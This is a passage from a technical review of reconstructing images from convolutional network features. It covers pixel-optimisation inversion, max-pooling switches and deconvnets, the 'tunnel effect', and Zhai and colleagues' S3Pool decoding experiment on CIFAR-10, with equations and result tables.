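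Rathjens and colleagues also tested cases between frozen and fully retrained encoders. They fine-tuned DETR and a Vision Transformer (ViT) on a mixture of two objectives, with weight λ on reconstruction and 1 − λ on the original task, for λ = 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. As λ fell, reconstructions got worse and task performance improved, and the effect on image quality was stronger in DETR. Some of what reconstruction requires seems to compete with what the task requires.

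Another way to study the training objective is to compare two frozen encoders that were trained differently, so that only the decoders need training. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares SigLIP, trained only to match images with their captions, and SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but was also trained to write captions and to predict hidden parts of images. With squared-error decoders trained on 115,000 photographs, SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested. SigLIP2 was also trained on text in more languages, so the improvement may not come only from the change in objective. The reconstructions were scored by how similar their embeddings were to those of the originals, using CLIP or SigLIP2 itself, so the result does not translate directly into pixel error.

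### Inversion by optimising pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used no decoder. They started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the image's features Φ(x) matched the recorded features Φ₀. Up to a rescaling of the image, the quantity they minimised is

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2} + \lambda_\alpha \lVert x\rVert_6^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\big]$$

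The second term keeps pixel values in a normal range and the third favours smooth images. The method uses no other assumptions about photographs. Each image took about 6 seconds on a graphics processor. The method also needs usable gradients from the network, which a trained decoder does not require.

In the two-pixel case, many images pool to 1, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.3). With the smoothness penalty alone, the optimiser would converge to (1, 1), which matches the pooled value exactly and has no difference between neighbours. Neither (1, 1) nor the decoder's (½, ½) occurs in the data, but (½, ½) has the correct average brightness.

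Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet at every processing step for 100 images, so their results include errors immediately before and after each pooling layer. The table lists these errors for three strengths of the smoothness penalty λ_V, each ten times the last.

| Pooling layer | Map size | Weak smoothing | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 55 → 27 | 11.3% → 21.9% | 22.4% → 30.3% | 45.2% → 54.1% |
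| second | 27 → 13 | 12.9% → 15.5% | 17.4% → 18.2% | 32.8% → 32.7% |
| last | 13 → 6 | 15.6% → 16.6% | 13.9% → 15.5% | 20.1% → 19.0% |

The error nearly doubles at the first pooling layer under weak smoothing. At the last pooling layer it hardly changes, and whether it rises or falls depends on the penalty. The standard deviations are around 5 points over 100 images, so a change of one point could easily be due to chance.

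The percentages in the first row measure distance between features, not between images, so they don't show how much information pooling loses. Mahendran and Vedaldi test how closely the optimiser can match the features at a given layer. If a layer gave the same output for every photograph, any image would match it perfectly and the error would be zero, even though the output held no information about the photograph. The scale also differs between layers, because each error is measured relative to the average distance between different images' features at that layer. Finally, max pooling passes gradients back only through the largest entry in each window, which may make the search harder for reasons unrelated to lost information.

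Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error of the optimised images in both feature space and pixel space. From CONV5 to FC8, the feature error fell from 19% to 9%, while the pixel error rose from 71% to 84%. By the conversion above, the mean image would have a pixel error of 71%.

The high pixel error is consistent with the method's purpose. In a longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) say they want images that differ from the original but still have its features, because the differences show what the network ignores. Running the search from several random starts gives several such images. For a photograph of a spoonbill, reconstructions from a late convolutional layer of VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier, had the bird's legs in different positions. A trained decoder would average the leg positions into a blur, and Mahendran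 and Vedaldi object that an "average pre-image" may be less useful for studying ambiguity. A decoder can't easily produce the alternatives, since its training data contain only one image for each feature vector. The optimisation approach is still used, for example in *Readout Representation* (2025), which applies it to both language and vision models.

The two methods led to different conclusions about position and colour. Optimised images from the fully connected layers contained several copies of an object in the wrong places, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered rough positions and colours from the same layers. This could happen if position and colour change the features only slightly. An optimiser that stops within 10 or 20% of the target may leave a small difference uncorrected, while a decoder can learn to amplify it. The decoder's results are therefore more relevant to what pooling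 retains, although the decoder has also learned where objects usually are.

### Decoders just before and just after pooling

Dosovitskiy and Brox's errors by layer do not isolate the effect of pooling either, because each AlexNet "layer" combines more than one operation. CONV1 and CONV2 each consist of a convolution, rectification, max pooling and a normalisation that evens out contrast between channels. CONV5 has the first three, and CONV3 and CONV4 have no pooling. Between the outputs of CONV4 and CONV5, a convolution reduces 13 × 13 × 384 values to 13 × 13 × 256, and pooling then reduces those to 6 × 6 × 256, so any difference in error between the two layers reflects both steps. Swin poses the same problem. Rathjens and colleagues read its features at the end of each stage, before the step that merges neighbouring patches, and PSNR fell from 35.6 dB after the second stage to 22.0 dB after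 the third. That drop includes the effects of the merging step and every transformer block in the third stage.

Isolating pooling takes two decoders on the same frozen network, one reading the rectified maps h just before the pooling layer and the other reading the pooled maps z just after it. Let f_h and f_z be the ideal decoders for each. Since z depends only on h, the expected pre-image given z is an average of the expected pre-images given h, and the same cancellation as before yields

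$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-f_z(z)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-f_h(h)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert f_h(h)-f_z(z)\rVert^2$$

The left side is the extra squared error that pooling causes, and it can never be negative. In the two-pixel case it is ½ − 0 = ½. The right side is also ½, the squared distance between (1, 0) and (½, ½).

Real decoders only approximate f_h and f_z, so they need to fall short by similar amounts. They should therefore share training images, loss, schedule and, as far as possible, architecture. Because the pooled maps are smaller, one option is to interpolate them to their original size and then use identical decoders. Repeating the training from several random starts shows how large a gap in error could arise by chance. With exact f_h and f_z, the equation makes the gap in error on new images equal to the average squared distance between the two sets of reconstructions. If these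 two values clearly differ, at least one decoder is still far from the expected pre-image, and the gap does not yet measure the effect of pooling.

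## Recorded positions of the maxima as extra information

A max-pooling layer can record where each maximum was, and a decoder that receives these positions, called switches, produces much sharper images. But the network's next layer receives only the maxima, so the extra sharpness is not evidence that the pooled features retained more detail.

### Unpooling with switches

In the 4 × 4 map x from the earlier example, the top left 2 × 2 window holds 1, 3, 4 and 2. Max pooling passes on the 4, and the switch records that it came from the bottom left corner. If a decoder later computes 3.7 for this window, unpooling writes 3.7 into the bottom left corner and zeros into the other three. The 1, 3 and 2 are still lost.

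The example's other map, x′, has the same pooled output as x. Unpooling that output with each map's own switches gives

$$x \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&2\\4&0&0&0\\0&0&5&0\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad x' \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0\\0&4&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The results differ. The second is exactly x′ because no window of x′ has more than one nonzero entry. If windows overlap, two can share a maximum, and unpooling then adds their values.

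Without switches, a decoder needs a fixed rule for placing values. Dosovitskiy and Brox always put the value in the top left corner of the window. A decoder can also copy the value to every position in the window, much as Calvo-González and colleagues repeat pooled features to fill the original grid.

Ordinary training also uses the switches. To adjust the filters below a max-pooling layer, it sends each error signal back to the position of the maximum, which is the same operation as unpooling. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) reports that a small CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 89.58% to 88.32% when the signal was instead copied to all four positions. The positions therefore influence the weights during training, but the pooled output omits them.

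### The deconvnet

The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus works down from a single activation to the pixels. At each layer it takes up to three steps:

1. Unpool the maps with the switches recorded for the image, if the layer has pooling.
2. Rectify the result. The classifier's own maps are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either.
3. Convolve with the classifier's flipped filters.

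Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, point out that this is nearly the same as computing the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. Unpooling and flipped filters are standard steps in that computation. The main difference is at the rectification. Let a be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, and g the signal that reaches it on the way down. The signal that continues downwards is

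$$\text{gradient: } g\cdot[a>0] \qquad\quad \text{deconvnet: } \max(g,0)$$

where [a > 0] is 1 if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient therefore needs a second kind of record from the image, a mask of which ReLUs were active. The deconvnet doesn't use the masks, so everything it has on this particular image comes from the starting activation and the switches.

The switches can hold a lot of information. In VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, five max-pooling layers with 2 × 2 windows produce about 1.5 million switches for a 224 × 224 image. At two bits each, they take up 3.1 million bits, compared with 1.2 million for the uncompressed image. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the switches are "peculiar to a given input image" and that the reconstruction therefore resembles a small piece of the original.

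The bit count overestimates the useful information, because switches are correlated and some record only noise. Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging*, ran a brain-segmentation network ten times with tiny random rounding errors. In the nearly uniform background of the scans, the position of the maximum changed from run to run while its value stayed the same. About two thirds of the values in the affected layers were pure numerical noise, yet the segmentations remained accurate.

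### What deconvnet pictures depend on

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tried the deconvnet on an ImageNet classifier that used strided convolutions instead of pooling to shrink its maps. Without switches, the deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. They then replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max pooling to obtain switches, and found that the deconvnet "fails completely" on the highest layers when switches are not used. They caution that the network had not been trained with pooling, which may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage.

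Their alternative, guided backpropagation, applies both rules at each ReLU and passes on max(g, 0) · [a > 0]. It worked equally well with and without switches. But the ReLU masks also come from the forward pass on the image, so even without switches, guided backpropagation uses information recorded from the image.

If a picture depends mainly on these records, the choice of unit should matter little. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet by keeping the records from one photograph and starting from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the deepest layers, and Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such pictures describe individual units poorly.

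They also found that switches were not the main cause of sharp edges. When they placed each value at the centre of its window and kept both rules at the ReLUs, the image was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. Rectifying on the way down mattered most for sharpness, followed by the ReLU masks and then the switches. This fits the results for guided backpropagation. It also means the importance of switches depends on what else the method takes from the forward pass.

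Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how switches alone can make a deconvnet picture recognisable. Take a filter w whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and an image patch y. The average of many such filters is zero. But if only the filters that respond positively to y count, the average is

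$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot[w^\top y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, up to a scale factor. Max pooling makes roughly this selection, since the largest response in a window is usually positive. Adding up the filters at the recorded positions therefore redraws the image, even if the filters have learned nothing.

Their experiment supported this. In a small network with 256 random filters, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a cat into noise. After they added a max-pooling layer, the cat was recognisable. In a trained VGG-16, the deconvnet's pictures were almost the same whichever class score they started from. They also hardly changed when a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a type of fur hat.

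### Trained decoders with and without switches

A trained decoder can make better use of switches, since it learns its own filters. In *Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders*, Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) call the pooled values "what" and the switches "where". The encoder passes the "what" to its next layer and the "where" to the matching unpooling layer in the decoder. The researchers trained two versions on MNIST digits, one with switches and one that copied each value across its window, and tested both with windows from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16. The reconstructed digits were clearly cleaner with switches. In a 16 × 16 window, a switch selects one of 256 positions, so it can carry up to 8 bits.

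But MNIST is an easy case. Zhao and colleagues note that its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a decoder with one unpooling layer could draw a digit by writing a 1 at each recorded position and ignoring the pooled values. They also trained the encoder together with the decoder, so the comparison doesn't show what a fixed classifier retains.

*Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (Zhang, Lee and Lee, 2016) compares two sets of decoders for a frozen VGG-16, both with architectures that mirror the network. One set placed every value at a fixed position, and the other used the recorded switches. From the last pooling layer, the reconstructions were blurry with fixed positions, but the decoder with switches recovered shapes well. It also gave reasonable reconstructions of cartoons, depth maps and a screenshot of text, although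 it was trained only on ImageNet photographs.

With AlexNet, the decoders that used switches reconstructed images almost perfectly from every layer, including the 1,000 class scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox had obtained only blurred images from those scores. Zhang, Lee and Lee concluded that the network's features preserve nearly all the information in the image except the spatial detail that max pooling removes. This conclusion assumes that the switches supply only that missing detail and the rest of the image comes from the features.

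Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much the records help by training decoders in the manner of Dosovitskiy and Brox and giving them switches, ReLU masks or both in addition to the features. With switches, the error on new images was 36% lower than with masks. Using both reduced it by a further 15%. Switches therefore help a trained decoder more than masks do, although masks did more to sharpen the pictures made without training. The comparison didn't include a decoder given only the features, so it doesn't show how much switches improve on ordinary pooled features.

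### Images from switches alone

De La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, removed the features. Their encoder has three blocks, each with two 3 × 3 convolutions followed by 2 × 2 max pooling, and the decoder mirrors it with unpooling layers. A layer between the encoder and decoder has input weights that are all zero, so it outputs the same constants for every image. The decoder therefore gets information about the image only from the switches.

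They used 40,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and trained the decoders to minimise squared error. Some encoders had random weights, and others had first been trained as classifiers. The encoder cannot improve during the reconstruction stage because no gradient passes through the switches. The table lists the root mean squared error (RMSE) on test images, for pixel values between 0 and 1. For random encoders, it also lists the results converted to peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR).

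| Filters in the three blocks | Switch bits per pixel and colour channel | RMSE, random encoder | RMSE, pretrained encoder | PSNR, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.75 | 0.146 | 0.155 | 16.7 dB |
| 6, 12, 24 | 1.75 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 17.2 dB |
| 16, 16, 16 | 3.5 | 0.121 | 0.116 | 18.3 dB |
| 12, 24, 48 | 3.5 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 18.9 dB |
| 32, 32, 32 | 7 | 0.092 | 0.095 | 20.7 dB |
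| 24, 48, 96 | 7 | 0.088 | 0.092 | 21.2 dB |
| 64, 64, 64 | 14 | 0.074 | – | 22.6 dB |
| 48, 96, 192 | 14 | 0.072 | – | 22.9 dB |

The original images use 8 bits per pixel per channel, so the two largest networks use more bits to record the switches than the image itself contains. Even the smallest network preserved edges well. Pretraining made reconstruction worse in five of the six networks where it was tried, so the result does not depend on the encoder having learned anything about objects.

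Networks with few filters produced dull colours, and de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that a switch records the position of the largest response but not its size. In a network without bias terms (constants added to the filter responses), doubling every input value doubles every response and leaves every switch unchanged. The decoder then has to estimate the overall contrast, and squared error favours a moderate estimate.

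The tunnel effect undermines the inference from the AlexNet and VGG-16 reconstructions. As de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues point out, if switches alone can yield a good image, a good image from features and switches together doesn't prove that the features preserved it. This is a particular problem for reconstructions from the class scores, because the decoder receives 1,000 numbers and the switches of every pooling layer below, including the first, which has the finest grid.

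But the pooled features may hold much of the same information as the switches. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for AlexNet's last pooling layer recovered roughly three quarters of the pixel variance without switches. Measuring the overlap would require three decoders on the same frozen network, one given the pooled values, one given the switches, and one given both. None of these experiments includes all three.

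### Which decoder to use

In the earlier two-pixel case, a switch would reduce the decoder's expected squared error from ½ to 0, but the next layer would still receive only the number 1, whichever pixel was bright.

A decoder used to measure what a pooling layer passes on should therefore have no switches from that layer or earlier ones. It can still recover some positions from the redundancy between channels, the effect that Bruna and colleagues analysed. Any position it recovers this way is also available, in principle, to the network's later layers.

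A decoder with switches measures what the pooled values and the recorded positions contain together. This is the right measure for systems that pass the positions along, as some segmentation networks do. Zhang, Lee and Lee instead supplied the positions to separate the detail lost in pooling from the detail lost in the convolutions. That requires a control decoder that receives only the switches, because the switches can also hide losses in the convolutions.

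## The CIFAR-10 experiment: decoding after two randomly sampling pooling layers

S3Pool keeps a different random selection of rows and columns each time an image passes through it. Zhai and colleagues froze a network with two such layers and trained a decoder on its features with the sampling switched off. They then decoded test images both with the sampling off and with it on. Most objects were recognisable either way, but with sampling on, parts of them had shifted or stretched. They concluded that the random layers in effect train the network on distorted copies of its training images.

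### Drawing rows and columns

After max pooling at a stride of one, S3Pool makes a random draw instead of keeping every second row and column:

1. Divide the map into horizontal strips of g rows and vertical strips of g columns.
2. From each horizontal strip, draw g/s rows at random without replacement, where s is the stride. Draw g/s columns from each vertical strip in the same way.
3. Keep the values where the drawn rows and columns cross, in their original order.

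If o is the full-size map after the maximum, and the draw gives rows r₁ < r₂ < … and columns c₁ < c₂ < …, the output is

$$z_{n,i,j} = o_{n,\,r_i,\,c_j}$$

The draw doesn't depend on the feature map index n, so all feature maps lose the same rows and columns and stay aligned with one another.

Zhai and colleagues call g the grid size. It controls how irregular the draw can be. Take the 4 × 4 map o from the earlier worked example, with s = 2 and g = 4, so that the whole map is one strip in each direction. If the layer draws rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 4, the result is

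$$o=\begin{pmatrix}4&3&2&2\\4&5&5&2\\2&5&5&2\\2&3&3&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary max pooling always takes the values where rows 1 and 3 meet columns 1 and 3, which are 4, 2, 2 and 5. With g = 4, there are 36 possible draws. With g = 2, the layer must take one row from each pair of rows and one column from each pair of columns, so there are 16.

In the network that Zhai and colleagues decoded, the first S3Pool layer receives 32 × 32 maps and has a grid size of 16. It randomly draws 8 rows from each of two 16-row strips. Each strip allows 12,870 selections, so there are 12,870², or about 166 million, possible sets of rows, and just as many sets of columns.

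The i-th kept row of a strip comes from row a if i − 1 of the drawn rows lie above a and 8 − i lie below it. The probability of this is

$$P(r_i = a) = \binom{a-1}{i-1}\binom{16-a}{8-i}\Big/\binom{16}{8}$$

with mean 17i/9 and variance 68 i(9 − i)/405. The fourth kept row can come from anywhere between rows 4 and 12, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 pixels, whereas ordinary downsampling always takes row 7. Near the edges of a strip the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 pixels.

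The spacing between kept rows also varies. Ordinary downsampling skips exactly one row each time. With S3Pool, half of the neighbouring pairs of kept rows in a strip were already adjacent in the full-size map, so that part of the picture does not shrink. One pair in ten has three or more missing rows between them, which squeezes that part of the picture.

The second S3Pool layer receives 16 × 16 maps, has a grid size of 8, and draws 4 of the 8 rows in each strip, which allows 70² = 4,900 sets of rows. Its strips line up with those of the first layer, and drawing 8 of 16 rows and then 4 of those 8 is equivalent to drawing 4 of 16 directly. A row in the middle of a strip of the final 8 × 8 map therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.9 pixels in the original image, which is only 32 pixels high. (The convolutions between the layers mix neighbouring positions, so this figure describes the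 centre of the region that a row summarises.)

### Test mode

In test mode, S3Pool averages each 2 × 2 block of o instead of sampling, so that the classifier gives the same output for the same image. Running the network many times with different draws and averaging its outputs would be slow. Another option is to replace each output value with its expected value over all draws, a weighted average of o with weights given by the probabilities above, but Zhai and colleagues found that this required too much computation for grids larger than the stride.

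For g = s = 2, this is exactly the expected value. For g = 16 it is an approximation, because the expected value for the fourth row mixes nine rows of o, while test mode mixes only rows 7 and 8. The two mixes have nearly the same centre (7.56 and 7.5), so test mode gets the position about right, but its output is sharper because it mixes fewer rows. Test mode also differs from ordinary max pooling. For the map o above, it gives 4, 2.75, 3 and 2.75. Zhai and colleagues also tried taking the top left value of each block at test time, but averaging consistently did better.

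The rule used at test time can greatly affect the error of a network with random pooling. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a layer that picks one value from each window with a probability proportional to its size. Weighting each value by that probability at test time gave an error of 15.2% on CIFAR-10. Taking the plain average instead raised the error to 53.5%, because the many zeros in a rectified map pull the average far below the values passed on in training. S3Pool can use plain averages because it draws rows and columns without regard to their values.

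### The reconstructions

For the decoding experiment, Zhai and colleagues used a trained network-in-network (NIN), a design that follows its larger filters with 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the channels at a single position. The part below the decoder has these layers:

| Layer | Filters | Output |
|---|---|---|
| convolutions of 5 × 5, 1 × 1 and 1 × 1 | 192, 160, 96 | 32 × 32 × 96 |
| S3Pool, grid size 16 | – | 16 × 16 × 96 |
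| convolutions of 5 × 5, 1 × 1 and 1 × 1 | 192, 192, 192 | 16 × 16 × 192 |
| S3Pool, grid size 8 | – | 8 × 8 × 192 |

They froze all the weights below the second S3Pool layer, put both S3Pool layers in test mode, and trained the decoder to reproduce the CIFAR-10 training images. Then they decoded 50 test images, five from each class, first in test mode and then with sampling switched back on.

In test mode, the decoder reproduced the shapes and locations of the objects but lost fine detail. With sampling on, most reconstructions still contained a recognisable object, but with what Zhai and colleagues describe as local rescaling and translation. These distortions were irregular and changed from run to run. Stretching or shifting the whole image would not easily reproduce them, but the uneven spacing of the kept rows and columns would.

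Zeiler and Fergus had seen something similar in their network with stochastic pooling. When they applied the deconvnet to the third-layer features of a photograph of a horse, each new draw of positions slightly deformed the picture. But those pictures depend on switches, which here record the drawn positions. When Zeiler and Fergus drew positions with equal probability instead, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if they did this in the lower layers. S3Pool also draws with equal probability, yet its reconstructions remain recognisable, probably because it takes the maximum first and then draws whole rows and columns for all feature maps at once. Stochastic pooling makes a separate draw for each window of each map.

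### Gaps in the published account

It isn't entirely clear which features the decoder received when sampling was off. Zhai and colleagues say in the text that they used test mode, but in the figure's caption they attribute the same pictures to "deterministic max pooling". According to their introduction, S3Pool can be reduced to standard max pooling at test time or combined with an extra averaging layer, so test mode could mean either. Averaging is more likely, because they state that all their test results for S3Pool use it.

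The difference affects both sets of pictures. Averaging blurs the features, so it may account for some of the detail missing in test mode. It also produces features that sampling rarely would. Ordinary max pooling corresponds to one possible random draw, the one that takes every odd row and column, but an averaged map generally corresponds to none. Kim and Kim (2024) point out in *Stochastic Subsampling With Average Pooling* that averaging preserves the mean of the features but reduces their variance, while random subsampling preserves both. A decoder trained on averaged features therefore receives unfamiliar inputs when sampling is on, which is one reason the distorted pictures should be interpreted carefully.

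Zhai and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye and reported no reconstruction error. The closest measurement is in *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* (2021), which pools photographs directly and compares the results with the originals. With 2 × 2 windows, the PSNR was 51.8 dB for average pooling, 47.6 dB for max pooling and 46.5 dB for S3Pool. But a photograph has only three channels, so this comparison leaves out the redundancy among 192 feature maps that helps a decoder recover lost positions.

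The text also omits the decoder's layers and training schedule, so readers can't judge how much detail the decoder itself lost. Both sets of reconstructions come from the same weights, which had adapted to random sampling during training, and Zhai and colleagues did not decode a network trained with ordinary pooling. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of max pooling on detail from the effect of training with S3Pool.

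Zhai and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in July 2017. The abstract there is nearly identical to the 2016 one, and neither mentions the decoder. The 2016 paper links to their experimental code. An independent PyTorch implementation of their method, by the GitHub user emedinac, reproduces one of their classification results. It reports errors of 6.9%, 7.0% and 7.1% for a 20-layer residual network, close to the published 7.09%. Its documentation covers only classifiers, so it does not help verify the reconstructions.

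### Sampling as data augmentation

Zhai and colleagues interpret the distorted reconstructions as pictures of what S3Pool does during training. Each time an image is used, the later layers receive different features, as if the image were bent a little differently. This resembles data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or slightly shifted ones, so that it learns to ignore such changes.

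They support this with classification errors, which the table gives as the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified. "Crops" are random shifts of up to four pixels and "flips" are mirror images. ResNet is a residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input.

| Network and downsampling | No augmentation | Crops | Flips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
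| NIN, max pooling and dropout | 10.68 | 10.11 | 9.75 | 9.34 |
| NIN, stochastic pooling | 12.86 | 10.97 | 10.47 | 9.14 |
| NIN, S3Pool | 9.30 | 8.77 | 8.04 | 7.71 |
| ResNet, strided convolution | 14.07 | 9.21 | 11.14 | 7.72 |
| ResNet, stochastic pooling | 9.94 | 8.60 | 8.06 | 8.58 |
| ResNet, S3Pool | 8.86 | 8.48 | 7.31 | 7.09 |

S3Pool has the lowest error in every column for both networks, and the same holds on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It adds 8% to the training time of NIN and 4% to that of ResNet. Zhai and colleagues say that S3Pool without augmentation beats the baselines with crops. The one exception is ResNet with stochastic pooling and crops on CIFAR-10, which has an error of 8.60%, against 8.86% for S3Pool without augmentation.

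The gains from crops and flips are better evidence of whether S3Pool works like augmentation than a low error alone, because any method that reduces overfitting could lower the error. In the ordinary ResNet, crops reduce the error by 4.9 points and flips by 2.9. With S3Pool, crops reduce it by only 0.4 points and flips by 1.6. This pattern would be expected if S3Pool already supplied small shifts. It cannot supply mirror images because it keeps the columns in order, as Zhai and colleagues note. The pattern is absent in NIN, where crops reduce the error by 0.6 points with dropout and by 0.5 with S3Pool.

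Comparing grid sizes tests the idea more directly, because a larger grid allows stronger distortion while the rest of the network stays the same. These results are for ResNet on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The second column gives the standard deviation of a mid-strip row in the first S3Pool layer, calculated as above.

| Grid sizes of the two layers | Row displacement (pixels) | Training error | Test error |
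|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.26% | 13.01% |
| 4 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.72% | 11.02% |
| 8 and 4 | 1.2 | 0.92% | 11.04% |
| 8 and 8 | 1.2 | 1.29% | 10.14% |
| 16 and 8 | 1.8 | 0.82% | 8.86% |
| 32 and 16 | 2.7 | 2.58% | 9.32% |

Test error falls as displacement grows to 1.8 pixels, then rises slightly when the grid covers the whole map. Each configuration has a single published result, so small differences may be due to chance, but the fall of about four points from the smallest grids to the best ones probably isn't. On STL-10, which has larger images and only 5,000 for training, the largest grids had the lowest error, 24.06%, compared with 35.14% for the smallest. Stronger distortion seems to help more when training images are scarce, as one would expect of augmentation.

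In the first of these tables, the NIN baseline adds dropout, which sets half of the values to zero at random during training, and the ResNet baseline uses strided convolutions instead of pooling, so neither is plain max pooling. *Detail-Preserving Pooling in Deep Networks* (2018) tests S3Pool against plain max pooling on CIFAR-10. S3Pool reduced the error of a NIN-like network from 9.42% with max pooling to 7.23%, and that of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.52% to 5.55%. In a VGG-style network, the error was 7.21% with S3Pool, 7.43% with max pooling and 7.12% with average pooling. The standard deviations between runs for this network were 0.14 to 0.20 points, so S3Pool had no clear advantage over average pooling.

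The benefit of S3Pool almost disappears on ImageNet. *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* reports that S3Pool raised the accuracy of six networks by 0.09 to 0.39 points, with ResNet50 going from 76.15% to 76.24%. ImageNet's training set is far larger than CIFAR-10's, so there is less overfitting to prevent, and the ResNets in this comparison have only one pooling layer to replace.

*Dropout as data augmentation* (Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues, 2015) reports a more direct test of the augmentation idea, for dropout. For an image x, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x* that produces nearly the same features without dropout as x does with it. If dropout works by augmenting the data, an ordinary network trained on such images should do about as well as one trained with dropout. They trained networks without dropout on x and x* in alternating passes, and these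 networks matched dropout's accuracy on MNIST and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-10. The networks had only two hidden layers, and Bouthillier and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to larger ones. They also argue that in a deep network, a single altered image is unlikely to reproduce the noise in every layer.

The distorted reconstructions look like candidates for x*, but an image decoded from a set of features need not produce those features when passed through the network, as the expected pre-image in the two-pixel example shows. Two tests could assess the reconstructions, though Zhai and colleagues report neither. One is to pass them back through the frozen network in test mode and measure how close their features are to the sampled ones. The other is to train an ordinary NIN on them and see whether its error approaches the 9.30% that S3Pool achieved without augmentation.

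## How random layers change the reconstruction

Zhai and colleagues trained their decoder with S3Pool's sampling turned off, then turned it on when decoding features. The shifted and stretched objects in their reconstructions depend on that choice. A decoder trained on sampled features would learn to reconstruct the original image, and it would blur whatever the sample left uncertain.

### Two decoders and a moving edge

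Write z̄ for the test-mode features of an image x and z̃ for its sampled features. The two decoders minimise different errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f_{\text{test}}(\bar z)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f_{\text{sample}}(\tilde z)\rVert^2$$

The second average runs over random draws as well as images. Dosovitskiy and Brox define the expected pre-image for random features too, and the ideal f_sample returns it for each sample. This does not hold for f_test when it receives z̃, because its training included no such features. f_test applies the rule it learned and draws each feature's content at that feature's place in the grid.

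A row of eight pixels is enough to show the difference. The first k pixels are dark (0) and the rest are bright (1), with all nine values of k from 0 to 8 equally likely. The layer keeps four of the eight values at random, in order, like one strip of S3Pool with a grid size of 8 and a stride of 2, but without the maximum step. In test mode, it averages neighbouring pairs, so an edge after the fourth pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and an edge after the third gives 0, ½, 1, 1. Each value of k gives a different test-mode output, so f_test can learn to reconstruct every row perfectly.

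With sampling on, the number of dark values among the four varies. The table lists the likely outcomes for an edge after the fourth pixel.

| Sampled features | Probability | Picture from f_test | Picture from f_sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 | 23% | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 .28 .60 .83 .96 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 51% | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 .12 .36 .64 .88 1 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 23% | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 .04 .17 .40 .72 1 |

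The test-mode decoder, f_test, always produces a sharp edge, but nearly half the time the edge is two or more pixels out of place. The other decoder, f_sample, produces a ramp that covers all the places where the edge might have been. The squared error summed over the row, averaged over all edges and random draws, is 0.81 for f_test and 0.56 for f_sample. But f_sample is less accurate when the features are clean. Given the test-mode features 0, 0, 1, 1, it has an error of 0.28, while f_test makes no error.

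A decoder trained on samples can also correct the disturbance if it has other evidence of where the edge is. If every training image had its edge after the fourth pixel, f_sample would draw it there whatever the sample was. The evidence can also come from the features. Suppose a second feature map held each pixel's number, and the layer kept pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7 in both maps. The edge would then have to lie between pixels 3 and 6, so the ramp would shrink to two grey pixels and its expected error would fall from 0.67 to 0.44.

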